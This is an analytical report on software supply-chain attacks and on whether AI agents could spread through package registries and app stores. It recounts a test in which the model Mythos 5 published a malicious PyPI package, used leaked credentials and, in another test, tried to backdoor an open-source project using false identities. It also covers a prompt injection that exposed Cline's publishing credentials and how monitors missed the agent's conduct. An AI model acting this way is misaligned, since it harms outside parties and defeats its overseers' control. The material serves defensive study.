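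*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security firm StepSecurity, reconstructs what followed. By 10:28 the attacker had released infected versions of 11 packages from Wray's projects. The worm had begun to spread beyond those projects at 09:38, and over the next three hours and 42 minutes it used its victims' credentials to publish infected versions of 433 more packages, including 141 from the business-software company ServiceTitan. In total, the attack infected 444 packages. It produced 2,212 infected versions because the worm also republished many old releases.

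The alarm came much faster than in the older cases. StepSecurity's automatic monitoring flagged the releases within minutes, and a public warning appeared on one of Wray's project pages at 10:17, less than 43 minutes after the first infected release. npm started removing packages at 10:39 and restored a clean version of keyv at about 11:15. But Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found that eight of the 11 original packages still offered the infected version by default a minute later. All 11 were safe by 18:10, though two packages from other companies, Picsart and Deliveroo, still offered infected versions by default.

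Removing malicious packages takes time partly because so many packages are published. GitHub receives more than 30,000 packages on npm every day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. Its software scans every version, but a person confirms each finding before the company acts, because even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. A worm that publishes a hundred packages an hour can keep spreading during that review.

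Other counts of ChainDrop differ widely. Microsoft and CERT-SE's *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), a Swedish government notice, both give more than 400 packages. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that the security firm SafeDep confirmed 79 packages directly in the registry and estimated 353, while Aikido, another security firm, counted at least 868. Timing explains only part of the difference. Aikido found almost twice as many packages as StepSecurity but far fewer infected versions (1,381 against 2,212), so the firms can't simply have counted the same list at different times.

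None of these figures measures how many computers ran the worm. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives the affected packages a combined 2 billion downloads a month, which measures their popularity. At 153.7 million downloads a week, keyv would be downloaded about 1.5 million times in the 100 minutes before npm restored the clean version. The real number of infected downloads was probably far lower, because the weekly figure covers every version of keyv. The infected version, 6.0.0, began a new series, so a project set to accept "any 5.x" would not have downloaded it.

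Withdrawing the packages did not get rid of the worm either. Microsoft found that the worm could leave files in a victim's source code that restarted it when a developer opened the project in a common code editor or Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It could also install a routine that did damage if the victim cancelled a stolen GitHub credential. Victims therefore had to clean their machines before cancelling stolen credentials, although security advice usually puts cancelling them first.

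### The cases compared

The time in the table runs from the first malicious release to the first warning or discovery, except where it says otherwise.

| Case | Link that failed | Reach | Time to discovery | Who noticed | What the attackers then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc and NotPetya, 2017 | The vendor's update servers | Much of Ukrainian business, then foreign firms | 74 days | Victims, when their machines failed | Every machine NotPetya could reach |
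| CCleaner, 2017 | The build | 2.27 million users | 28 days | An outside security firm | 40 PCs |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build | Fewer than 18,000 customers | 261 days | A victim that was also a security firm | 9 US agencies and about 100 companies |
| 3CX, 2023 | An employee's login, then the build | Some of 600,000 customer companies | A week from first alarms to public warning | Customers' security software | Fewer than ten machines with a fuller backdoor, in the security firm Kaspersky's data |
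| XZ Utils, 2024 | Trust in a maintainer | Test and fast-moving editions of Linux | 34 days | One engineer, by chance | None known |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Publishing credentials | Over 500 packages | GitHub learned of it a day before public disclosure | Outside researchers made it public | Stolen credentials, number unknown |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Publishing credentials and build servers | Over 500 to 796 packages | About 3 hours at Postman | Staff at affected companies, among others | Data from at least 500 GitHub users |
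| ChainDrop, August 2026 | A maintainer's account, then publishing credentials | 444 packages by StepSecurity's count | Minutes for automatic monitoring, 43 for a public warning | Automatic monitoring and outsiders | Credentials from more than a dozen organisations |

Attacks are now discovered much faster, but the table exaggerates the improvement. The newer attacks were easy to notice because they produced hundreds of unexpected releases in a few hours, and several companies now sell services that monitor npm for this pattern. A quiet attack on a single vendor might still last for months. The table also includes only attacks that were discovered. The XZ Utils backdoor was found because one engineer investigated a half-second delay, which suggests that other attacks have gone undetected.

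Someone other than the vendor or project at fault almost always discovered the compromise. Postman is a partial exception, since its own staff spotted the strange releases, but only after the worm had been publishing under the company's name for three hours.

### Machines reached and machines used

SolarWinds' attackers had a way into up to 18,000 organisations and are known to have exploited about 109, or 0.6%. In the CCleaner attack, the share was 40 of 2.27 million PCs, or roughly one in 57,000. These numbers are less reassuring than many people think, because nearly everyone who received the malware escaped serious harm only because the attackers chose to hold back. A human operator had to study each network, then find and extract anything worth stealing, and each extra victim increased the risk of discovery. The SolarWinds backdoor could shut itself down on machines that its operators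 didn't want.

NotPetya had no such limit because it needed no operator after its release. It damaged whatever it reached, including companies its makers may not have meant to hit.

The npm worms fall in between, because they automated the break-ins and credential theft but left much of the rest to people. At Trigger.dev, somebody used the engineer's stolen login to copy the company's source code for hours. About 17 hours after first using the login, they began vandalising the code. The team cut off access within four minutes of noticing and restored all 199 damaged branches within seven hours. Other victims hadn't reported this kind of vandalism, and Trigger.dev suspects that a person may have done it by hand after the worm finished.

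Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had a similar experience in May 2026. The worm took the company's credentials on 11 May. Grafana replaced credentials that day but evidently missed at least one, which an intruder used on 14 May to alter and copy source code. An extortion demand followed on 15 May, and Grafana's security team learned of it the next day. If the worm took data from at least 500 GitHub users in November, as Datadog estimates, the attackers must have had far more stolen logins than they had time to exploit.

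An AI agent could do that remaining work. The SolarWinds attackers needed skilled people to make sense of an unfamiliar network, decide what mattered there and act on it. An agent that arrived in an update could attempt all of this on every machine at once, so the share of machines that past attackers used is a poor guide to how many an agent would use. For CCleaner, a better starting point would be the 2.27 million users who installed the compromised version, minus those whose machines couldn't run the agent or gave it nothing useful to do.

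That reduction could be large, because an agent needs either a model account or a powerful machine, and the npm worms needed neither. Current agents are also unreliable and poor at stealth. Thousands of them would attract attention quickly, as did NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in 2024. A careful attacker might therefore tell an agent to stay quiet on most machines, and the old gap would return, but an agent that spread by accident would have no such instruction.

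Early discovery would help less than one might expect. NotPetya's victims knew within hours that something was wrong, but by then much of the damage had already happened. npm began removing ChainDrop's packages 64 minutes after the first release, but the worm went on publishing for more than two and a half hours. Taking over the domain used in the SolarWinds attack worked because the backdoor relied on that one place for instructions, which an agent with its own model would not have to do.

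Old copies of a worm can also come back. Woollacott reported that the worm code Aikido found on npm in September 2026 had been absent for 111 days. To bring it back, someone needed only a saved copy and an account that could publish.

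## What AI agents have already done in distribution channels

AI agents have already appeared in public software channels in three roles. In February 2026, someone used a product's update to install an unrelated agent. In a test that Anthropic disclosed in July, an agent published malicious software on PyPI. In late July, an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. None of these agents spread copies of itself.

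### OpenClaw inside a Cline update

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as a code editor extension or as a command-line tool on npm. At 11:26 UTC on 17 February 2026, somebody used one of Cline's publishing credentials to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, lists only one change from the previous release, an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source harness discussed earlier.

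Cline published a clean version at 19:23. Seven minutes later it deprecated the bad one, which adds a warning to the release but leaves it in the registry. By then the bad version had been available for just over eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000.

This was a real attack, not a test, so nobody had switched off safeguards for it. Another AI agent had helped make it possible. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company set up Claude in December 2025 to read incoming problem reports and let it run commands while doing so. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and instructions hidden in the text could steer the model, a trick known as prompt injection. This gave outsiders a way to reach Cline's publishing credentials.

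The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January, but Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February. The company then removed the process within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for npm. npm's management page showed no active credentials, so the staff thought they had finished. Eight days later, somebody used the credential they had missed. The Hacker News reported that the attacker's identity and purpose were unclear.

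### Why malware checks pass an unwanted agent

Malware scanners mostly compare files with known malicious code or flag suspicious behaviour, such as collecting passwords. Neither method works well on OpenClaw. Many developers had installed the same code on purpose and want it to run commands, read files and use their accounts. The installation was wrong only because the machines' owners hadn't agreed to it, which a scanner can't detect by examining the file. OSV's entry therefore classes the Cline release as malicious and OpenClaw as legitimate.

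A company could block OpenClaw on its own machines. npm could hardly do the same without cutting off everyone who uses it by choice.

The Cline release itself was much easier to catch. Likhith describes how StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it after 14 minutes because it came from a different publishing account and lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases had carried. It also had a new installation script. Plate reports in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that a system at the security firm Endor Labs detected the same differences. None of them depends on what the release installs, so this kind of check also works when the installed software is harmless. It would have had fewer differences to detect if the attacker had published through Cline's own automated process, as the ChainDrop attacker did with keyv.

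The early alarm could protect StepSecurity's customers, but it didn't take the release down, so everyone else could go on installing version 2.3.0 for more than seven hours. OSV published its entry on 19 February, about 52 hours after the release, so a scanner that relied on that database would not have flagged the version while it was available.

### From downloads to running agents

Several things have to happen before a download becomes a working agent:

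running agents = downloads × share that leave OpenClaw on a lasting machine × share of those where it starts × share of those with a working model account

The 4,000 downloads were ordinary traffic. Plate reports 418,545 downloads of Cline for the 30 days up to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Some of that traffic comes from mirrors, security scanners, and build servers that use the tool once and then wipe everything. At least some machines ended up with OpenClaw, since Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day, according to The Hacker News, but Microsoft's statement included no figure.

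Security firms disagree about whether OpenClaw then started. Likhith warns that it sets up a background service that survives a restart and keeps running after the owner removes Cline. Plate found that this release neither installed nor started the service. Plate's account is more convincing, because the added instruction only installed the package. Likhith seems to be describing how OpenClaw behaves once somebody has set it up. A new copy would also need access to a model. Unless owners later found OpenClaw and configured it, this release probably started almost no agents.

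Plate thinks the attack was more like a prank, which fairly describes the damage. But the attacker had access to developers' machines for eight hours, and no control kept the agents from running. The damage was limited because the attacker chose to install something that did nothing.

Cline was also lucky that the credential it failed to replace was the one for npm. It had replaced those for its editor extensions, and it now says 11 million developers use its VS Code extension alone. Many of them let it update automatically, so a similar mistake with the extension credentials could have affected far more people than the npm release did.

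Updating Cline to the clean version did not remove OpenClaw, so each owner had to find and remove it. Nobody could count the installed copies of OpenClaw, and Cline had no channel through which to change or stop them.

### Mythos 5 publishes a package

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the company's first account of the security exercise mentioned earlier, in which Claude models reached the real internet because of a misconfiguration. In the most relevant incident, Claude Mythos 5 was given a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. The model had its usual safety training but not the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products.

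Mythos 5 decided it could get into the fictional target company by publishing a malicious package on PyPI. It settled on this plan by about the 70th of its 1,881 actions but didn't publish a package until about the 1,400th. Meeting PyPI's requirements for a new account took up most of the session, which delayed the agent but didn't stop it. A person might well have given up, or realised that no exercise would ask for this.

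Fifteen systems installed the package and ran its code. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's database. PyPI's automatic defences then removed the package.

Anthropic has given three figures for how long the package was available. In July it said "roughly one hour". In September it first reported about 90 minutes, then corrected this the next day to less than an hour. The July figure and the correction are compatible, so the 90-minute figure looks like a mistake.

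In July, Anthropic identified one of the 15 systems as a security company's scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to see what they do. If so, no ordinary developer ran the code. The package was new and no real project depended on it, so, unlike keyv, it had no existing users to receive an update. Mythos 5 showed that an agent can start without a publishing credential and obtain one, but no one already trusted its new account.

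PyPI's defences removed the package quickly and without a human reviewer, but it had already been installed 15 times. The system that leaked its credentials was meant to detect malicious packages. Anthropic thinks the vendor had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

Removing the package also didn't stop Mythos 5, which had published it. Mythos 5 went on to prepare a second malicious package and stopped only because its session ran out of time. Anthropic didn't discover any of this until 24 July, the day after it began searching 141,006 old test runs. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face had prompted the search. Two of the three organisations affected by the incidents in Anthropic's July report hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

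### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that the models had been given false information. An agent that has been told it has no internet access may reasonably mistake a real website for part of the exercise, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

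Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) largely withdraws that judgement. It attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and to recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also admits that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

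The strongest evidence comes from experiments with the session's record. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result it had received from the systems it contacted, without any context. The fresh copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% of them during the session. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but rarely did so once it had a plan that depended on the internet being fake.

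The researchers also restarted the session from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

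Reminding Mythos 5 of the rules worked for a short time. The researchers inserted a message limiting the task to the named systems. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when that message was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more steps since. A rule given at the start of a session lasting many hours may therefore have much less effect than its author expects.

The September explanation is better supported, though it has weaknesses. Anthropic was investigating its own product and used other language models to score many of the results. The reruns also began partway through a session that had already gone wrong, which may have made further misconduct more likely. Anthropic tried to read the model's internal state but found only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down.

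The operational explanation also has merit, since Anthropic still thinks a properly sealed test would have prevented all of the incidents. But programmers can seldom work on a sealed network, because their coding agents often need the internet to download components. Their machines may also hold credentials for publishing software, so either the agent's judgement or a separate check on its actions has to prevent harm.

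Anthropic tested several such checks on the record of the Mythos 5 session. The filters in its public products would have blocked the work almost immediately. A check in its coding product, Claude Code, that reviews each action before it runs would have blocked 66% of the actions. A monitor that reads records afterwards flagged only about 1% of them, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor also treated it that way. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

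Mythos 5 was worse than Anthropic's other models in this respect, partly because Anthropic trained it without exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company had also made a version with those exercises, but didn't release it because staff found it less usable. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake.

Later models did better in a simulated repeat of the scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two later models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real PyPI.

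### Mythos 5 approaches an open-source project

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared seven models on two simulated networks. The institute gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had the providers' cyberattack filters switched off to measure the models' full ability. Across 122 runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations.

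| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects in contained settings.

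Human review was the control that worked, but UK AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases because no technical barrier would have stopped the agents if review had failed. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time. The institute detected it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

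The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but Mythos 5 was a stranger in a hurry. It had not first built up a record of useful contributions, as the XZ Utils attacker did, and an agent with such a record would be a much harder test for a maintainer.

The conditions also made misconduct more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think no solution existed within the rules. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to involve outsiders, because UK AISI assumed their training made this unnecessary. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

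For the same reason, Mythos 5's 21% rate doesn't show how often a programmer's agent would do this in everyday use. Anthropic found seven runs with attacks on real systems among 141,006, including one that its first search missed. That share doesn't measure everyday use either, because the runs covered many models and tasks, and only some had a live connection.

### Outside reviews

UK AISI's follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), supports Anthropic's September explanation. The researchers recreated the original test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results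 in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day, 23 October, and confirms the count of nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43.

METR does not appear to have published its own findings on either set of incidents by early December 2026. Its agreement with Anthropic provides for an initial eight weeks of work, which the two can extend, and gives METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. When UK AISI published its report in August, it was still working out the scope of a METR review. METR's October document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assesses a company risk report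 from August, using only that report as evidence, and is not one of these investigations.

### How close any of them came to spreading

To spread through an update channel, an agent would have to deliver a working copy of itself that then delivered another. The Cline release delivered a harness, OpenClaw, but a person had put it there, and it had no instruction to publish anything. Mythos 5 did publish a package, but it contained code for collecting credentials, with no model or harness. Anthropic found no attempt by any of its models to copy itself out. The code that Mythos 5 offered to the open-source project was also a means of solving the exercise, and each agent was still working on its assigned task.

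One episode in the UK AISI test comes closer. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up. UK AISI reports that agents in later runs found and used these. No agent copied itself, but part of the first agent's work outlasted it and changed what later agents did. The messages and instructions were text, which is all a personality self-replicator needs to pass on.

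The successors existed only because UK AISI kept starting new runs. Once it stopped them, no agents in the test were left to act on the messages, and the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

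## How app stores vet publishers and updates

Mythos 5 needed only an account to publish on PyPI, whereas Apple's App Store and Google Play examine both the publisher and the program before listing an app. An unwanted agent would therefore have more difficulty entering these stores than an open registry, but their reviewers mostly judge an app by how it behaves during review.

### From a new account to an update

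To publish on the App Store, a developer pays Apple $99 a year and proves who they are. Google charges $25 once and, according to Gadget Hacks, has checked Play publishers' identities since July 2023. Google also requires new developers with personal accounts to run a two-week trial with at least 12 testers before they can publish to everyone. An AI agent with a stolen card could pay either fee but would find it harder to produce a passport and a dozen testers, although people sell both online.

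The developer then uploads the finished program. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* tell developers to give reviewers a working login, turn on any servers the app needs and explain features that aren't obvious. Apple scans the file for malware, and a person reviews the app. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and its human reviewers use generative AI models to find more complicated tricks.

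Both stores also review updates. Apple requires a specific description of every new feature and rejects vague descriptions. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025, along with more than 1.2 million new apps.

The stores also watch apps after release, because a developer can submit a harmless puzzle game and turn it into a fraud later. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for this in 2025. Google rechecks published apps, and its Play Protect scanner, which comes with most Android phones, also scans apps from other sources. These later checks catch many bad apps, but usually after people have installed them.

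### Extensions that change hands

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, and many of them can read and change every page a person visits. Google charges publishers a one-time $5 fee to use its Chrome Web Store. It reviews new extensions and updates, largely with software, and Chrome installs approved updates silently. Chrome asks the user again only if a new version requires broader permissions. Someone who buys a popular extension from its owner therefore gets its users and the permissions they already granted, and Chrome doesn't normally tell those users about the sale.

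The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by putting idle tabs to sleep, had about 2 million users when its developer sold it in June 2020. Within months, the new owner released a version that could run scripts from an outside server. Google removed the extension in February 2021 and disabled it in users' browsers.

An extension can also become malicious without being sold. In December 2025, the security firm Koi described a group it calls ShadyPanda, which ran several ordinary extensions for years, then used an update in 2024 to make five of them malicious. Those five had about 300,000 users. An attacker can also take over a publisher's account. In December 2024, somebody tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into granting access to the company's store account, then released a malicious update to an extension with about 400,000 users. The update passed Google's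 review and stayed up for about a day.

Several AI companies now offer browser extensions with agents that click and type on websites where the user is already logged in. Anyone who took over one of these extensions would get a working harness and access to those accounts without having to deliver an agent.

### What the stores stop and what they miss

Apple and Google both publish yearly totals. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps* gives Google's figures for the two earlier years.

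| Store and year | Stopped before publication | Developer accounts closed |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, 2025 | Over 2 million submissions | 193,000 |
| Google Play, 2025 | Over 1.75 million apps | Over 80,000 |
| Google Play, 2024 | 2.36 million apps | 158,000 |
| Google Play, 2023 | 2.28 million apps | 333,000 |

The two stores' figures aren't comparable, because Apple counts submissions and a developer can submit the same app several times. Apple rejected about 22% of the 9.1 million submissions it reviewed, including about 443,000 over privacy and 371,000 as spam, copies or otherwise misleading. It rejected only about 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features, the category closest to a concealed agent.

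Google thinks its totals have fallen because its checks discourage bad developers. That may be right, but the totals would also fall if more harmful apps were getting past the checks, so they don't show how well review works.

The independent study *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) used an antivirus company's records from 12 million Android devices over four months of 2019. About 0.6% of the apps people installed from Google Play were malicious or otherwise unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app stores. Play still accounted for 67% of unwanted installations because it accounted for 87% of all installations. The data are old, and people who run antivirus software on their phones may not be typical.

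More recent evidence points the same way but doesn't show what share of apps are malicious. The security firm Zscaler found 239 malicious apps on Google Play between June 2024 and May 2025, which had been downloaded 42 million times in total. The best-known independent check of Apple's App Store is from 2021, when the Washington Post judged nearly 2% of the 1,000 highest-earning apps to be scams. Those apps mostly overcharged people, so the finding is better evidence of Apple's tolerance of bad business than of malware.

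The record for extensions looks worse. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Hsu, Tran and Fass counted 10,426 extensions containing malware among those available between July 2020 and February 2023. These had about 280 million users in total and had stayed in the store for 380 days on average. The user total counts a person once for each malicious extension they installed. The researchers relied largely on Google's own reasons for removing extensions, so their count leaves out malware that Google missed. Google replied that malware made up less than 1% of installations from the store in 2024. Both figures can be correct because the store has so many installations.

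### Code that arrives after review

Reviewing an app does little good if the app can later download code that wasn't reviewed. Apple's guideline 2.5.2 therefore requires apps to be self-contained and forbids them to download or run code that changes their features. Apps on Google Play may update themselves only through Play and may not download compiled code from elsewhere. Google makes an exception for code that runs in an interpreter or a web page with only indirect access to the phone's functions, as long as the result doesn't break its other policies.

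Apple has enforced its rule unevenly. AppleInsider's *Apple begins strictly enforcing rule that prohibits iOS app updates* describes an earlier round of enforcement in 2017, when Apple acted against services such as Rollout, which let developers change the code of installed apps without waiting for a review. Many of those changes were ordinary bug fixes and security patches, which have to wait for review under the rule.

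AI revived the dispute through "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and an AI model writes it. Apps built for this generate new code after they have passed review. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reports that Apple held up updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode. Apple wanted Replit to open generated programs in a separate browser instead of showing them inside the Replit app, and it wanted Vibecode to stop generating software for Apple devices. Apple said the policy wasn't aimed at vibe coding apps in particular.

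Apple treated a third app, Anything, more harshly. It accepted the app in November 2025, blocked its updates from December and removed it on 26 March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). The developer had just submitted a version that opened previews in a web browser, the change Apple had asked Replit to make. The app returned on 3 April, although Index.vn's *Apple blocks AI programming apps*, which draws on TechCrunch, reports that Apple removed it twice.

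9to5Mac's interpretation is that Apple accepts apps that help people build other apps, but not apps that can change their own behaviour outside review. That distinction is sensible, but Apple applied it late and inconsistently. Critics also suspect a commercial motive. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, a collection of developers' reactions, includes the argument that Apple could lose money if people make software that never passes through its store. Moving a preview to a separate browser probably improves security only modestly, since a web page inside an app already runs under restrictions. But the app can give the page access to some phone functions that an ordinary browser would not.

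The line between content and software is hard to draw. *Rejected for Guideline 2.5.2*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes an app whose users share templates for AI prompts. A template contains a form and some text, which a server passes to a model. Apple rejected the app for letting users "install apps created by other users". The developer suspects the reviewer misread the word "install" on a button, and may well be right. But a few paragraphs of text can turn a general model into a different tool, so the reviewer's objection wasn't absurd.

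### When the agent changes and the app doesn't

Suppose the photo editor from earlier gains an assistant. The phone app sends the user's request to the company's server, which adds its own instructions and passes everything to a hosted model. The model replies with text or a request to use one of the app's tools, such as "rename these files". Apple reviews the app in March and finds that the assistant sorts holiday pictures. In April the company switches to a more capable model, rewrites the instructions and connects the server to customers' email accounts. None of this changes the program on the phone, so the company has no update to submit for review.

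Guideline 2.5.2 doesn't clearly cover this, because the phone downloads only text. Apple's guidelines allow chatbots and plug-ins outside the reviewed file, and make the developer responsible for their conduct. Apple's rule against undocumented features would cover a serious change of purpose, but somebody would have to notice the change. A privacy rule might apply sooner. PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure* reports that in November 2025 Apple extended its disclosure requirements to AI, so sending users' data to a new company's model could require new consent.

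Chrome's rule has the same weakness. Extensions in its current format must include all their program logic and may fetch only data from outside. A model's reply counts as data, but in an agent that reply determines what the agent does next.

Review still helps, because it limits what a changed agent can do. An iPhone app can't read other apps' files, install another app or run freely in the background. Apple's guidelines also forbid apps from opening the phone's functions to outside plug-ins and chatbots without permission, or sharing a user's data with them without asking the user each time. Mac App Store apps may not start themselves at login without consent or leave processes running after the user quits. An agent confined to such an app would have great difficulty copying itself elsewhere.

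However, many agents run outside the apps that phone stores review. If the photo editor's agent runs on the company's server and holds a publishing credential there, people use the phone app only to talk to it. The agent would keep running even if Apple removed the app from its store. Most coding agents reach computers through package registries, editor extensions or their vendors' own installers, so no phone store reviews them.

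*EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the European Union ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. The order is good for competition, but it will probably give more companies' agents deep access to people's phones and give app store reviewers more agents to judge.

Index.vn reports that submissions to the App Store rose 84% in one quarter, partly because of AI coding tools. Apple says its reviewers, with help from machine learning, have kept up.

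### Google's developer verification

App review protects only people who use the store. Android has always let owners install apps from elsewhere, which is called sideloading, and Google identified more than 27 million new malicious apps outside Play in 2025. In response, Google is requiring developers to identify themselves wherever they distribute their apps. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) describes the plan, which began on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand with seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Google intends to extend it to all apps on certified Android devices worldwide in 2027. Verification establishes who is behind an app but doesn't involve a review of what the app does.

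Android users can still install apps from unregistered developers. They must first turn on a setting, confirm who they are, restart the phone and wait 24 hours, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay is meant to disrupt scammers who pressure victims over the phone. There is no wait when installing from a connected computer with Android's developer tool. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing government identification or paying a fee.

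The campaign Keep Android Open objects that other developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms, hand over identification and list their apps. On its site, the campaign also wrongly claims that the scheme will have "no opt-out". The 24-hour route is an opt-out, although Google controls it and could make it harder to use. In a reader poll that Keverenge cites, 82% either called the approach overkill or thought it made Android less open, but readers of an Android enthusiasts' site are not a random sample.

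The privacy objection is stronger, since some developers, such as those who write tools for dissidents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. The concern about F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, is also stronger. F-Droid builds and signs many of its apps itself, so it isn't clear who should register them, and it has called the plan an existential threat. It is continuing for now, and *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) describes a complete rewrite of its app.

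Verification would make it harder for an agent to register as a new publisher, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI. An agent using hobbyist accounts would need at least 50 to reach 1,000 phones. But verification does little against a stolen publishing credential, because the malicious release then comes from a publisher Google has already verified.

### Apple's notarization and the Digital Markets Act

Apple was stricter than Google and for years allowed ordinary iPhone users to use only its own app store. In 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology platforms, forced Apple to permit other stores and direct downloads from developers' websites in the EU. Apple still reviews all of those apps through a process it calls notarization.

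Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes notarization as a baseline check by software and people. The check covers malware, serious faults, fraud and whether the app does what its developer claims, but not most of Apple's content and business rules. Notarized apps may not download executable code. After the check, Apple encrypts and signs the app. If Apple later decides that an installed app contains known malware, it can stop the app from opening, whichever store it came from.

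Apple argues, on security grounds, that a website has no store operator watching over it, so a dishonest developer could harm people for a long time before anybody noticed. Having a store operator is an advantage against runaway agents because one company can block a bad app everywhere. Nobody could do this to the copies of OpenClaw that the Cline release installed.

Critics reply that a company with this power can use it for other purposes. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2025), from the Free Software Foundation Europe, argues that notarization leaves Apple in control of software that people deliberately get outside its store. Because Apple encrypts and re-signs each app, users also can't confirm that the program they run matches the published source code. FSFE prefers F-Droid's approach, in which several independent groups check software openly and users choose which of them to trust. F-Droid shows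 that this can work for a few thousand open-source apps, but it is much less certain that it would work for millions of commercial apps whose source code outsiders can't see.

A real case supports the worry about misuse. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, from the App Store after the US Justice Department demanded it.

That month, in ARTICLE 19's *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025), two civil-liberties organisations asked the European Commission to investigate Apple's notarization, a question the Commission had left open. They also objected to Apple's conditions for running a rival store, which then included either a €1 million letter of credit or a million installations a year.

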